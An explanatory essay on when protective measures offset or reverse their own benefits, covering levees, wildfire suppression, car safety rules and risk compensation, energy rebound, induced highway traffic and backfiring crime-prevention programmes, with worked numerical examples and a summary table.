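Moving the water can still reduce the total damage. Croghan (2013), in *Economic Model for Optimal Flood Risk Transfer*, modelled a river with a city on one bank and farmland on the other. If a levee saves the city $5 million a year but causes the farmers $1 million in extra flood damage, total damage falls by $4 million, and the city's savings could compensate the farmers several times over. If the opposite bank instead held another city that lost $6 million, the levee would increase total damage by $1 million.

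Compensation does not always reach the people who suffer the loss. The federal government set aside large areas along the lower Mississippi as floodways, where the river could overflow to relieve the levees, and paid landowners for the right to flood their land. White noted that the payments did not reach the sharecroppers, who were the main victims when the government used the Birds Point floodway in 1937.

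### When more damage is worth accepting

Counting only flood damage leaves out what people gain from living on floodplains. Edwards and Thurman (2025), in *Water Removal Institutions in the Lower Mississippi River Valley*, point out that the valley's lowland counties now contain some of the most fertile and heavily farmed land in the United States. Widespread farming there was impossible until people could keep out and drain the excess water. If new farms earn $3 million a year and lose $0.5 million of it to floods, the levee has increased flood damage but left the valley $2.5 million a year better off, before subtracting the cost of the levee.

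White would have agreed with the principle. He wanted the best use of floodplains rather than the least possible damage. He praised New Orleans as a wise adjustment, where people carried on business behind a levee with the river high above their streets. In 2005 the city's defences failed during Hurricane Katrina, and most of it flooded. Judging whether White was wrong would require weighing that disaster against the benefits of living and trading there for the previous sixty years.

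A stronger version of the argument holds that the gains from developing land near water generally exceed the flood losses. Ezra Boyd, a graduate student at Louisiana State University, reached this conclusion in a report commissioned by Levees.org, a group with an interest in levees. According to Insurance Journal's *Counties with Levees Are Some of the Nation’s Most Economically Sound* (2010), 28% of American counties had levees or other flood protection, and these counties held 55% of the population in 2004. But many large cities grew up beside rivers for trade, and the county figures include people who live far from any levee. Although a great deal depends on places with levees, these figures don't establish that the levees are the reason.

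The purpose of a levee also matters. In CapRadio's *Scientists Say Levees Can Increase Flood Risk and Long Term Damage* (2016), the geologist Nicholas Pinter accepts levees that protect existing dense, valuable development, such as downtown Sacramento. He objects to the levees around Natomas, a neighbourhood of the same city, because they were meant to encourage billions of dollars of new construction. Since that construction was intended, flood damage to it is arguably part of a trade-off rather than a revenge effect. Pinter complains that developers take the profits while residents and taxpayers bear the long-term risk. Developers may therefore build even where the expected damage exceeds the benefit.

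### Rules that weaken the effect

Insurance can correct this if its price reflects the danger. White argued that such premiums would make owners more aware of the hazard and encourage them to move unprofitable uses off the floodplain. Public relief tends to have the opposite effect, because it pays part of the cost of building there.

Since 1973 American law has required flood insurance for properties in high-risk areas with federally backed mortgages. The requirement stops at the edge of the 100-year floodplain. Sanchez, a researcher quoted by NC State, says owners outside that line need not buy insurance or meet strict structural requirements, so development clusters just beyond it even though the danger continues. A levee can have the same effect by putting land on the exempt side. Premiums that declined gradually with the risk would remove the incentive to build just past the line.

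Building rules, such as requiring raised floors, can reduce the damage from a rare flood without preventing people from using the land. White also estimated that good warnings and emergency plans could reduce average losses in most cities by at least 15%, and by up to half in favourable conditions. Ding and colleagues found that the levee effect in the United States has gradually reversed, and suggest that laws and regulations may be responsible. The timing is consistent with this explanation, but it does not show which rules worked. Rules can also make housing more expensive, so Ostriker and Russo argue that it is uncertain in principle whether floodplain regulation does more good than harm.

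Governments can also weaken the effect by limiting what they promise to protect. If people expect the government to defend any neighbourhood once it has enough houses, they have a reason to build first and wait for the levee. Ouazad and Kahn simulated a government that could commit in advance and one that could not. The first built levees but let them gradually wear out, while the second built a much larger system and drew three to four times as many people into the floodplain.

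## Fire suppression and severe wildfires

Levees can add to later danger by attracting buildings, and fire suppression can do so by letting unburned fuel build up. The extra fuel may make a later fire hot enough to kill trees that would have survived a smaller one. Severe fire, which kills most or all of the trees, is now far more common in some American forests than it had been for centuries. It is harder to say how much of the increase comes from suppression, because the climate has become hotter and drier over the same decades.

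### From the 1910 fires to the 10 a.m. rule

In August 1910, during a summer of drought, fires burned more than 3 million acres (1.2 million hectares) of northern Idaho and western Montana in two days and killed 85 people. *US Forest Service History* treats this "Big Blowup" as the start of the agency's long tradition of aggressive firefighting. But for years afterwards, the Forest Service also tried to keep costs down and let some fires burn. According to Earl Loveridge's 1944 account, reproduced by the Forest History Society (2023), this generally did not lead to disaster while the weather was wet. A dry period of more than 20 years began around 1917, and disastrous fires became frequent.

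In 1935 the Forest Service adopted the 10 a.m. policy, which required crews to control every fire by 10 a.m. the day after it was reported or, if they failed, by 10 a.m. the following day (*The USDA Forest Service*). The policy called for "fast, energetic, and thorough suppression of all fires in all locations" (quoted in Donovan 2005). The Civilian Conservation Corps, a public works programme of the 1930s, had given the agency a large supply of labour. Donovan argues that to use this labour, the agency often had to stop considering whether land was worth the cost of protecting. Much of the land was abandoned farmland or logged forest with little market value.

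The policy changed as ecologists learned what fire does in a forest. *Slow Awakening* (Arno, 2018) dates the turning point to the late 1970s. Managers began to let some wildfires burn under supervision (managed fire) and to light fires on purpose in safe conditions (prescribed fire). Further changes in 1995 and 2014 reinforced this approach, according to the National Interagency Fire Center's *The History of Wildland Firefighting*.

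### How unburned fuel builds up

In dry forests of ponderosa pine and similar trees, fires used to burn along the ground every few years. They consumed grass and dead wood and killed most saplings, while thick bark protected the large trees. A tree that survives such a fire often keeps a scar, which researchers can date from the tree's growth rings.

*Recent high-severity wildfires in a dry-conifer landscape are unprecedented over five centuries* (Wion, Stevens and colleagues, 2026) is based on 1,240 scarred trees from 110 sites in the Jemez Mountains of New Mexico. Between 1508 and 1899, large fires occurred there about every three years, and the longest gap was 12 years. The next significant fire after 1899 came in 1977. At the earlier rate, the mountains would have had about 20 large fire years between those dates. Without those fires, saplings grew into dense stands and dead wood accumulated,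 so a fire could more easily climb from the ground into the tops of the large trees.

Firefighting caused only part of this build-up. Large fires stopped in the Jemez Mountains decades before the 10 a.m. rule. After the railway reached New Mexico in 1879, ranchers brought in millions of sheep and cattle, which ate the grass that had carried fires from tree to tree. Settlement also ended the Indigenous practice of setting fires there. Loggers later removed many of the large, fire-resistant trees. Researchers use the term "fire exclusion" for the combined effect of grazing, the loss of Indigenous burning and active suppression. Estimates of the harm done by fire exclusion therefore overstate the harm done by firefighting alone.

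### Why the fires that escape are severe

Suppression also makes the average fire more severe in a way that needs no extra fuel. Crews can easily put out a mild fire but cannot stop the most intense ones, so the land that still burns does so mainly in hot, dry and windy weather. Researchers call this suppression bias. Suppose that crews prevent 95% of the mild burning in a forest and half of the severe burning:

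| Hectares burned per year | Without suppression | With suppression |
|---|---|---|
| Mild | 900 | 45 |
| Severe | 100 | 50 |
| Total | 1,000 | 95 |
| Severe share | 10% | 53% |

The share of burned land that burns severely is five times as high, but the area that burns severely is half as large. A rising share alone therefore does not mean that fire suppression has increased the harm it was meant to prevent.

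Fuel build-up could cause a revenge effect later. Suppose suppression is meant to reduce severe burning from 100 hectares a year to 50, but after several decades the extra fuel triples the 50 to 150. Suppression then adds 50 hectares a year instead of sparing 50, an offset of 200%. But if crews had already spared 50 hectares a year for 60 years, the higher rate would have to last another 60 years to cancel out the earlier reduction. It would take less time if the later fires did lasting damage that the earlier ones would not have done.

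*Fire suppression makes wildfires more severe and accentuates impacts of climate change* (Kreider, Higuera and colleagues, 2024) compares suppression bias with the overuse of antibiotics, since both remove the mild cases and leave the extreme ones. The comparison is limited because severe fires don't multiply as resistant bacteria do. The bias skews each year's fires toward severe ones, but it doesn't grow from year to year unless the weather or the fuel changes.

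Kreider and colleagues used a simulation to estimate the size of the bias, because there is almost no landscape without firefighting to serve as a control. They generated 1,000 ignitions, each with its own weather, and simulated every fire under five policies. One policy had no suppression. In three others, crews arrived after one, two or four hours and put out mild fires more readily than intense ones. Under the last, "progressive" policy, crews mostly left the mildest burning alone and focused on more intense fire. They varied the dryness of the fuel in one set of runs and the amount of fuel in another, and simulated 5 million fires in each set.

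Under the most aggressive suppression policy, the share of each fire that burned severely was on average more than double the share with no suppression. Average severity rose by 0.21 points on a three-point scale, as much as about a century of drying would raise it under a high-emissions climate scenario. The largest 1% of fires accounted for 91% of the area burned, compared with 4% when nobody fought the fires. The 91% figure is similar to the 98% in the actual United States record. Progressive suppression cut the severe share by about 15 to 17%.

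As the simulated climate dried, the area burned grew by 5.0% a year under the most aggressive suppression policy and by 1.8% a year without suppression. But the faster growth began from a much smaller area, and suppression still reduced the total area burned. The simulation could not have produced an increase in that total from suppression, because suppression only made fires smaller than they would otherwise have been. Each fire also started with the same fuel under every policy, which leaves out the fuel build-up that could cause such an increase. The results are good evidence that suppression bias is large, but they don't show that suppression has increased the amount of severe burning.

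### Total burning is still below its old level

Parks, Guiterman and colleagues (2025), in *A fire deficit persists across diverse North American forests despite recent increases*, compared tree-ring records from 1,851 sites in the United States and Canada with maps of fires from 1984 to 2022. In an average year before 1880, about 6% of the sites burned. At that rate, the sites would have burned 4,346 times during the 39 modern years, but they burned only 989 times, 23% of the expected number. Even in 2020, the modern year with the most widespread fire, 6% of the sites burned, about the same as in an average year before 1880 and well below the 29% that burned in 1748.

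Measured by total burning, these forests show no reversal. Severe burning could still have increased if the severe share rose enough to outweigh the decline in fire. With 23% as much fire, that share would have to be more than about 4.3 times its old level (1 ÷ 0.23). If 5% of the burning was severe before 1880, the modern share would have to be about 22%, and if 20% was severe, about 87%. Whether there is a reversal therefore depends heavily on how severe the old fires were, and researchers disagree about that.

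Tree scars form only where trees survive, so the sites are mostly in forests that had frequent, mild fires. The 23% therefore does not apply to every forest on the continent.

### The reversal in New Mexico

The Jemez Mountains provide the strongest evidence of a reversal. Since 1995, fires have burned about 103,000 of the 240,000 hectares that Wion and colleagues studied, and about 61,100 hectares (59% of the burned area) burned severely. Severe fire destroyed the forest at 35 of the 110 scar sites, where trees had survived repeated fires for centuries.

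To test whether equally severe periods could have occurred in the past, the researchers took patches of severe fire matching the modern ones in size and total area and placed them at random on the map hundreds of times. Every arrangement hit some of the scar sites, and on average 38% of the sites burned severely in any 30-year period. If severe fire had ever been this extensive since 1500, many of the scarred trees could not have survived to be sampled. The number of severely burned hectares has therefore risen, as well as their share.

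Researchers could sample only places where old wood remained, so the network may underrepresent earlier severe fires. But other evidence also suggests that those fires were small. Shrubs take over where large patches of conifers die, and the middle of a large patch may stay treeless for decades or centuries because conifer seeds rarely travel more than 100 metres. The largest such patch from before 1995 covered only 368 hectares.

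The severe fires have burned stored fuel without ending the danger. About a third of the burned land in the Jemez Mountains has burned more than once since 1995, and studies elsewhere in the West have found that severe fires tend to be followed by more severe fires. If recent rates continue, Wion and colleagues project that about a quarter of the 1995 forest cover will remain by 2115. This projection depends heavily on the footprint of the 2011 Las Conchas Fire, which contains about 70% of the severely burned land.

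A better baseline than the past would be today's climate without fire exclusion, because the Southwest is now in a long and severe drought that would probably have made fires worse anyway. The closest comparison comes from protected areas where managers began to allow more fire in the 1970s, such as the Gila Wilderness in New Mexico and parts of Yosemite National Park. Fires there now burn nearly as often as they once did, and Parks and colleagues report that this has reduced the risk of severe fire. These areas have warmed too, so climate alone is unlikely to explain the losses in the Jemez Mountains. However, some lightning fires continued to burn in them throughout the 20th century, so they may have started with less stored fuel.

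Some researchers reject the general claim that fire exclusion has made western dry forests burn more severely. *Examining Historical and Current Mixed-Severity Fire Regimes* argues that mixed-severity fires were normal in ponderosa pine and mixed-conifer forests, and finds no evidence that exclusion greatly increased severe fire there. *Are High-Severity Fires Burning at Much Higher Rates Recently than Historically* concludes that recent rates of severe fire in dry forests are within or below the historical range. It also reports that severe burning had increased in the southern Rockies and parts of Arizona and New Mexico, but not in the northern Rockies or the Pacific Northwest.

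Both papers predate the very large fire years of 2020 and 2021, so their evidence on recent trends is out of date. Their argument about the distant past still matters, because a reversal is much less likely if a large share of past fire was severe. The case for a reversal is strong in the Jemez Mountains and fairly strong in similar dry forests of the Southwest, where fires used to be frequent and mild. The question remains unsettled for western dry forests as a whole.

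### How much is due to climate

*Intensifying Fire Season Aridity Portends Ongoing Expansion of Severe Wildfire* (Parks, Coop and Davis, 2025) used satellite images to measure severity in every western forest fire of at least 400 hectares from 1985 to 2022. The area burned each year increased 10-fold, and the area burned severely increased 15-fold. Most of the rise in severe burning therefore came from more fire overall, since the share of burned area that burned severely grew only 1.5-fold. In 2020, 46% of the burned forest burned severely.

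Both increases occurred in every broad type of western forest, including those where fires were always rare and suppression has had little time to add fuel. Differences in summer dryness statistically account for about 60% of the year-to-year variation in both burned area and severely burned area. The researchers expect that by mid-century, the average burned area will be 2.9 times its 1985–2022 level and the average severely burned area will be 4 times its level in that period.

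Abatzoglou and Williams (2016), in *Impact of anthropogenic climate change on wildfire across western US forests*, attributed about 55% of the increase in fuel dryness between 1979 and 2015 to human-caused climate change. They estimated that this climate change added 4.2 million hectares of forest fire from 1984 to 2015, nearly doubling the area that would otherwise have burned. Wallace (2025) likewise attributes most of the recent increase in burning to dryness caused by rising temperatures.

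Fuel and climate make each other's effects worse, so the rest shouldn't be assigned to suppression. Suppose that 100 hectares would burn severely with neither extra fuel nor warming, 200 with either one alone, and 400 with both. Removing either one would avoid 200 of the 300 additional hectares. Each therefore accounts for two thirds of the increase, and the two shares add up to more than 100%. The estimate by Abatzoglou and Williams also covers all forest fire, not only severe fire, so it can't be used to determine how much of the severe burning comes from suppression.

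### Where suppression has stored little fuel

Stored fuel is a poor explanation for severe fire in forests that naturally burn severely but rarely, such as high-elevation spruce and fir forests and many stands of lodgepole pine. If a site burns once every 200 years on average, 90 years of perfect suppression would prevent less than half a fire. In the Jemez Mountains, more than 20 large fires would once have burned in the same period.

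Warming can nevertheless bring more fire to these places. In *Warming enabled upslope advance in western US forest fires*, Alizadeh, Abatzoglou and colleagues (2021) found that high-elevation fires had moved uphill by 7.6 metres a year, close to the 8.9 metres a year that dry air had moved. They estimate that this exposed another 81,500 square kilometres of mountain forest to fire between 1984 and 2017. They attribute the change to the climate because fire exclusion had less influence on these wet forests.

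Chaparral, the dense shrubland of California, is another exception. It normally burns in intense fires that kill most of the growth above ground, so a severe fire there is not a sign that crews have put out too many mild ones. Parks and colleagues' tree-ring study offers little evidence about shrubland, but its 39 sites in Mediterranean California had burned 56% as often as expected, a much smaller deficit than in most other regions. Other researchers have found that the shrublands of the Great Basin, between the Rockies and the Sierra Nevada, burn more than they did in the past, so suppression has not left a shortage of fire there.

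In parts of the eastern United States, excluding fire has instead made forests less likely to burn. Shade-tolerant trees have moved into the old oak and pine woods, and their damp shade and leaf litter hinder fire. Elsewhere in the East, however, highly flammable shrubs have spread beneath some pine stands. Severe drought can also still produce intense fires, as it did in the southern Appalachians in 2016.

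### The homes and lives that suppression protects

People fight fires to protect lives and homes as well as forests, and none of these studies estimates how many lives and homes suppression saves. Even in the Jemez Mountains, the evidence that suppression brought about the harm it was meant to prevent applies only to forest loss, not to deaths or property damage.

Firefighting can keep fire away from places people value. In *How Fire History, Fire Suppression Practices and Climate Change Affect Wildfire Regimes*, a simulation of Mediterranean landscapes, strong active suppression reduced the area burned by up to about 89%. The reduction was similar under a worse climate scenario. Rising losses of homes are weak evidence that suppression fails, because many more people now live in or beside flammable vegetation, much as people have moved onto land behind levees.

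But successful protection can leave a town surrounded by fuel. *Fire deficit increases wildfire risk for many communities* reports that about 74% of communities in Canada's boreal forest are surrounded by mostly older forest, with no more than 10% burned in the past 30 years. Forest near towns had generally burned less than forest in the wider region. Residents may have been safer for decades and now face a greater risk from a fire that crews cannot stop. Whether they are worse off overall depends on what the fires that crews put out would have destroyed.

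### Bringing back mild fire

In dry forests, managers can reduce stored fuel by removing small trees and then lighting a prescribed fire. Parks and colleagues, citing a 2024 analysis of many studies, say this combination is generally the most effective treatment where fires used to be frequent or moderately frequent. At Eglin Air Force Base in Florida, prescribed fires now burn longleaf pine forests every 1 to 10 years, as often as they burned historically. The tree-ring researchers recommend 10 to 100 times as much prescribed fire, along with thinning and more managed wildfire.

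A warmer climate will leave less time for prescribed burning. *Climate change is narrowing and shifting prescribed fire windows* projects that about 2°C of global warming by 2060 would reduce suitable days in the western United States by 17%. They would fall by 25% in spring and 31% in summer, but rise by 4% in winter.

Letting more wildfires burn takes less labour but is harder to do safely near homes. Kreider and colleagues suggest that crews keep putting out fires aggressively around buildings and let more mild fires burn elsewhere. This would expose people to light smoke more often and require managers to predict which fires will stay mild. Some people also expect crews to put out every wildfire. Suppression bias may strengthen that expectation, because people who have seen only the fires that escaped suppression have little reason to think any fire could be useful.

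## How often protective measures are offset or reversed

Researchers study antibiotic resistance, levees and fire suppression partly because they suspect that these measures have gone wrong. To learn how often protective measures lose their benefit, they also need results for measures that nobody suspects. Research on cars goes back the furthest, to the 1970s, when economists began arguing about risk compensation among drivers. Researchers have since measured offsets in energy efficiency, road building and crime prevention. Most of the offsets they found are between 0 and 100% of the expected benefit, and clear reversals are uncommon.

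### Peltzman and the first car safety rules

In 1966 the United States issued its first national safety rules for cars, which required seat belts and other safety devices. The economist Sam Peltzman tried to measure their benefit by using earlier years to project how many people would have died without the rules, then comparing that number with the actual deaths. In the interview *Sam Peltzman Thinks You Should Belt Up* (Peltzman and Strong), he recalls that his research assistant could find no benefit. The rules appeared to have caused more accidents, but these tended to be less harmful, so the number of drivers killed stayed the same, an offset of 100%.

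Peltzman (1975), in *Regulation of Automobile Safety*, was more cautious about the cause, calling the evidence "broadly consistent with some increase in driver risk-taking". His critic Robertson (1977), in *A critical analysis of Peltzman's "The effects of automobile safety regulation"*, summarized the result as fewer deaths inside cars but more among pedestrians and other people outside them. In both versions, the rules had no net benefit.

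As with levees, the conclusion depends heavily on the baseline. If Peltzman projected too few deaths without the rules, he would have missed lives the rules saved.

Other economists got different answers. *Automobile safety regulation and offsetting behaviour* (Crandall and Graham, 1984) found some risk compensation, but the direct protection from the devices was much larger. *A Note On Peltzman's Theory Of Offsetting Consumer Behavior* (Garbacz, 1985) re-estimated Peltzman's model with richer data and found little or no compensation. *Buckle up or slow down* (Chirinko and Harper, 1993) came closer to Peltzman's result, with a large but imprecise estimate of compensation and only a modest net effect on deaths.

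Peltzman now calls his study "a primitive piece of work" and says he would ask an undergraduate who submitted it to redo it. He still believes that regulation provokes some offsetting response, though he never advised anyone against wearing a seat belt. He says his critics also accept that there is some offsetting response, but they disagree with him about its size.

### Seat belt laws

Seat belt laws provide a better test because American states adopted them at different times. New York was the first, in December 1984, and by 1997 every state except New Hampshire had one. *The Effects of Mandatory Seat Belt Laws on Driving Behavior* (Cohen and Einav, 2003) combined figures on belt use and road deaths for the 50 states and the District of Columbia from 1983 to 1997.

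Researchers tested for risk compensation by looking at deaths among people outside cars. A driver's seat belt does not protect pedestrians, cyclists or motorcyclists, so if belts make drivers more reckless, deaths in these groups should rise with belt use.

Cohen and Einav isolated the changes in seat belt use that belt laws had caused, and found that a 1% rise in use reduced deaths among car occupants by about 0.13%, with no significant effect on deaths outside cars. A simple comparison between places shows more deaths both inside and outside cars where belt use is higher, but this may be because people buckle up more where the roads are dangerous. When Cohen and Einav compared each state with itself over time, more belt use went with fewer occupant deaths. They think some earlier studies reported harm from seat belts because those studies had not separated cause from effect.

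Cohen and Einav's results also show how a large offset can appear without any risk compensation. The US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) expected to save 5,536 lives a year if belt use rose from 68% to 90%. Cohen and Einav estimated 1,500 to 3,000, which gives an offset of 46 to 73%. They traced the gap to the agency's method, which inferred belt use from drivers in fatal crashes, a rate that differs from the one observers record at the roadside. The forecast was too high, so most of the shortfall is not a revenge effect.

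Some researchers have found that seat belt laws were followed by more deaths outside cars. William Evans and John Graham (1991) studied states where police could fine people for not wearing a belt only after stopping them for another offence. After these laws took effect, deaths rose by 8.7% among pedestrians, 14.3% among cyclists and 3.4% among motorcyclists, while deaths among car occupants fell by about 8%.

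About 35,000 car occupants and 5,000 non-occupants died each year in the period that Cohen and Einav studied. An 8% fall in occupant deaths would save 2,800 lives a year, while a 10% rise in non-occupant deaths would add 500 deaths, cancelling about 18% of the gain. Non-occupant deaths would have to rise by 56% to cancel all of it.

Anderson, Liang and Sabia (2022), in *Mandatory Seatbelt Laws and Traffic Fatalities*, repeated Cohen and Einav's analysis and extended it to 2019. Laws that let police stop a driver solely for not wearing a belt reduced occupant deaths by 5 to 9%. The effect of weaker laws was smaller and depended on the statistical model. Their main models showed no change in deaths outside cars, but when they gave populous states more weight, some versions showed an increase after states strengthened their laws. It therefore remains possible that additional deaths among pedestrians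 and cyclists offset a small part of the benefit.

Their results over time bear on the disagreement between Wilde and Tenner about new devices. Occupant deaths were about 5% lower in the first year of a strict law and about 8% lower after four years or more. Under Wilde's theory, the reduction should have shrunk. Growing compliance could explain why it grew, but Cohen and Einav found that belt use rose as soon as a law took effect and that the law caused no further change.

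Leonard Evans (1991), in *User Responses to Changes in Traffic Systems*, reviewed a wide range of road safety measures using a formula equivalent to the offset:

actual reduction = (1 + *f*) × expected reduction

His *f* is the offset with the sign reversed, so an *f* of −0.3 is an offset of 30%. He judged that *f* for compulsory seat belts lay between −0.1 and 0.2, an offset between 10% and −20%. He thought a negative offset slightly more likely, perhaps because fastening the belt reminds a driver that crashes happen.

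### Antilock brakes in Munich taxis

Antilock brakes stop a car's wheels from locking when the driver brakes hard, so the driver keeps more control on a slippery road. They shortened braking distances and helped drivers avoid obstacles on test tracks. A German researcher used records of crashes in cars without antilock brakes to predict that fitting them to every car would reduce severe crashes by 10 to 15%.

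Biehl, Aschenbrenner and Wurm randomly assigned taxi drivers in Munich to cars with and without antilock brakes. Random assignment matters because risk-taking drivers may choose antilock brakes, which could explain why German insurers found more crashes among cars that had them. In the taxi trial, the two groups had about the same number of crashes. Some types of crash were less common with antilock brakes, and others were more common.

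*Improved safety through improved technical measures* draws on accident data collected from 1981 to 1983 and a study of the drivers' behaviour and attitudes in 1985 and 1986. It identifies six ways the drivers compensated, including paying less attention because they felt safer. Evans adds that drivers seemed to reduce their caution on snow and ice by more than the better brakes justified.

If the forecast for severe crashes also applied to crashes in general, the offset was about 100% by number of crashes. But the additional crashes were milder than the ones the brakes prevented, so the offset was smaller by harm. Suppose the brakes prevent ten crashes that would have done 5 units of damage each, while careless driving causes ten that do 2 units each. The number of crashes doesn't change, but damage falls by 30 units instead of 50, an offset of 40%.

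The trial did not establish how other drivers respond to antilock brakes. NHTSA investigated an apparent rise in single-vehicle crashes among American cars with antilock brakes and concluded that changes in driving behaviour did not explain it.

Two other experiments in Evans's review found partial offsets. In Sweden, drivers with studded tyres took a bend faster than drivers without them, but not fast enough to use up all the extra grip. In the other experiment, researchers varied how quickly a stationary car could accelerate and asked drivers to judge the last moment they would cross in front of an oncoming car. The more powerful setting added 0.50 seconds to their safety margin, but they accepted gaps 0.37 seconds shorter, which offset 74% of the gain.

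### When people compensate

James Hedlund reviewed the evidence on risk compensation in a lecture published in 2000. He proposed four conditions that make compensation more likely:

- **Visibility:** people notice the measure.
- **Effect:** it changes how a task feels or how safe they believe they are.
- **Motivation:** they have something to gain from changing their behaviour.
- **Control:** they are free to change it.

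Most drivers don't know whether their car has steel beams inside its doors, so the beams don't meet the visibility condition and the offset should be close to zero. Antilock brakes meet all four conditions. A driver can feel them working on a slippery road, may want to arrive sooner and is free to speed up. But better brakes give a train driver little freedom to go faster on a railway whose signals automatically enforce the speed limit.

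In 1986, Lund and O'Neill expected people to compensate more for measures that prevent accidents than for measures that reduce injuries. Drivers with better brakes notice right away that the car stops sooner, but they don't notice what a belt or airbag does until there is a crash. The contrast between the Munich taxis and the seat belt laws fits their expectation well.

Studies of NASCAR, the American stock-car racing series, have found especially strong risk compensation, perhaps because a racing driver gains far more from a slightly higher speed than a commuter does. Results from racing or taxi driving may therefore overstate the offset among ordinary motorists.

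Hedlund's conditions can show where compensation is plausible, but not how large it will be. He also drew them up after many of the results they explain were published, so they need testing on newer measures.

Face masks in the COVID-19 pandemic were such a test. Everyone could see them, many people thought they reduced the risk, and people often wanted to stand closer together and were free to do so. All four conditions suggested that mask wearers would keep less distance. *Effect of face-covering use on adherence to other COVID-19 protective behaviours* (Millest, Saeed and colleagues, 2024) reviewed 47 papers and found no consistent evidence for or against compensation.

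In 10 of 13 laboratory experiments, people kept less distance from someone wearing a mask than from someone without one, but in five of six field experiments they kept the same distance or more. One of the laboratory experiments also measured how far apart people normally stood. Participants kept their normal distance from people with masks and moved further away from people without them, so the difference in that experiment came from extra caution around bare faces rather than carelessness around masks.

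*People interact closer when a face mask is worn* found some compensation but called it "at best partial". These studies measured behaviour rather than infections, so they do not show how much of the masks' protection was offset. People who stand slightly closer may still infect each other less often if the masks work well.

The evidence on cycle helmets is similarly mixed. According to the literature review in *Are car safety systems associated with more speeding violations*, one study found that men, but not women, rode faster with a helmet, while another found no effect on speed. A meta-analysis, which pools the results of many studies, found that helmets reduced injuries and found only limited evidence of any negative effect.

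### Measures that did harm

Evans's strongest example of a reversal is the painted pedestrian crossing. Herms counted accidents over five years at 400 marked crossings and 400 unmarked ones. Drivers hit 177 pedestrians at the marked crossings, killing 18, and 31 at the unmarked ones, killing three. More people used the marked crossings, but each pedestrian was still about twice as likely to be hit there. Evans suggests that the paint made pedestrians feel safe without making drivers more careful. However, the pedestrians chose where to cross, so the difference could partly reflect who preferred the marked crossings.

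Traffic engineers in Israel made the green light blink for its last two or three seconds to warn drivers that it was about to change. Crashes increased. Some drivers apparently decided early to go through, then changed their minds and braked, and the cars behind ran into them.

Some apparent reversals are unconvincing. After Anambra State in Nigeria required motorcyclists to wear helmets, deaths rose from 5 in two years to 18 in the next two, and deaths per registered motorcycle rose by 171%. Evans considers the result uncertain because much larger studies elsewhere found that helmet laws helped, and better record-keeping could have made casualties seem to rise.

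Airbags caused deaths directly, without any change in behaviour. In 1996 McCarthy compared 1,500 lives saved in the United States with 22 infants killed, an offset of about 1.5%. The harm fell on a small group, so the offset for infants must have been far higher than the average. NHTSA credits frontal airbags with saving more than 50,000 lives by 2017, while the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety attributes about 290 deaths to airbags inflating in low-speed crashes between 1990 and 2008. The periods differ, but the offset has probably fallen below 1%. Most of the 290 deaths occurred in cars made before 1998, when manufacturers began fitting less forceful airbags.

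### Rebound in energy use

Economists use the term "rebound" for the share of expected energy savings lost when greater efficiency leads to more use. A more efficient car makes each journey cheaper, so its owner may drive more. Suppose someone drives 10,000 km a year and replaces a car that burns 8 litres per 100 km with one that burns 6. Fuel use should fall from 800 litres to 600. If the owner now drives 11,000 km, it falls only to 660, so 60 of the expected 200 litres of savings are lost, a rebound of 30%. Fuel use would exceed the original 800 litres only if the owner drove over a third more than before.

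Gillingham, Rapson and Wagner (2016), in *The Rebound Effect and Energy Efficiency Policy*, reviewed estimates of how much more energy people use when using it becomes cheaper. They found that most estimates from rich countries imply that this direct rebound offsets about 5 to 40% of the expected savings from efficiency, and concluded that existing research did not support claims that rebound reverses those savings.

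Direct rebound doesn't include effects elsewhere in the economy. The car's owner may use the money saved on fuel to pay for a flight. If many people buy less fuel, its price falls and others buy more. Cheaper energy can also help the economy grow, which increases demand for energy. *Energy efficiency and economy-wide rebound effects* (Brockway et al., 2021) reviewed studies that tried to include these effects and concluded that the effects may offset more than half of the expected savings.

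Researchers can estimate direct rebound by comparing similar households or following the same ones over time. Estimates for whole economies rely much more on models and their assumptions, because researchers cannot observe the same economy without the efficiency gains. Some of these models produce rebounds above 100%, which economists call "backfire", although the typical estimate is lower. A large rebound could make efficiency a weak way to cut emissions but still leave people better off, since they get more transport or heating from the same amount of fuel.

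### New roads and new traffic

The strongest evidence of a full offset comes from roads built to relieve congestion. In *The Fundamental Law of Road Congestion*, Duranton and Turner (2011) found that the distance people drove on interstate highways in American metropolitan areas grew roughly in proportion to the highways themselves. If a city adds 10% more lanes and traffic also rises by 10%, each lane carries as many vehicles as before, so the delays return.

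Like levees, roads often go where governments already expect growth. Duranton and Turner accounted for this by using differences in cities' highways that stemmed from a 1947 highway plan, the railways of 1898 and the routes of early explorers. These influenced where highways went but presumably did not otherwise affect how much people drove decades later. Driving still increased almost one for one with highway capacity.

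The central estimate was slightly above one for one, but the excess was too small to be evidence of a reversal. The offset applies only to congestion, not to other purposes such as letting more people and goods travel.

### Crime prevention and behavioural programmes

The rate of reversal is easier to estimate for social programmes, because researchers have reviewed hundreds of controlled evaluations. In *When crime prevention harms*, Welsh and Rocque (2014) examined systematic reviews of crime prevention programmes and found that about 4% of the evaluations reported harm.

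The best-known harmful programme is Scared Straight, which took teenagers into prisons, where inmates described life inside to frighten them away from crime. Petrosino and colleagues combined randomised trials that had compared participants with similar teenagers who did not visit a prison, and found that the participants' odds of offending afterwards were about 1.7 times as high. Many people had thought the programme worked because most of the teenagers in an early version stayed out of trouble afterwards, but many of them might have done so without it.

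Odds are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't. If 40 in 100 teenagers would have offended without the programme, odds 1.7 times as high mean that about 53 offend with it, which is 13 more. If the organisers had expected the programme to prevent ten of the 40 from offending, the offset would be 1 − (−13/10), or 230%.

Programmes that try to change everyday habits can also backfire. For example, a household that learns it uses less electricity than its neighbours may start using more. In *Learning from Behavioural Changes That Fail*, Osman and colleagues (2020) collected interventions that had failed or backfired and analysed how they went wrong. Because they looked for failures, their count can't be used to estimate how often such interventions fail.

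### The results compared

| Measure | Main design | Typical offset | How often reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| US car safety rules | National trends over time | About 100% in Peltzman's study; usually lower in later ones | Not established |
| Seat belt laws | Comparison of states over time | Close to 0% from changes in driving | No reversal in total deaths in Cohen and Einav or Anderson and colleagues |
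| Antilock brakes | Randomised trial in taxis | About 100% by number of crashes; less by harm | None in the trial |
| US airbags | Estimates of lives saved and lost | About 1.5% in 1996; probably below 1% later | None overall |
| Painted crossings | Comparison of 800 crossings | Above 100% | One study, so no rate |
| Face masks | Review of 47 papers | Unknown | Unknown |
| Energy efficiency, direct effect | Responses to energy costs | About 5 to 40% | No support for reversal in Gillingham and colleagues' review |
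| Energy efficiency, whole economy | Mainly economic models | More than 50% | In some models |
| New US highways | Comparison of metropolitan areas | About 100% for congestion | Not established |
| Crime prevention | Controlled evaluations | Not calculated | About 4% of evaluations |

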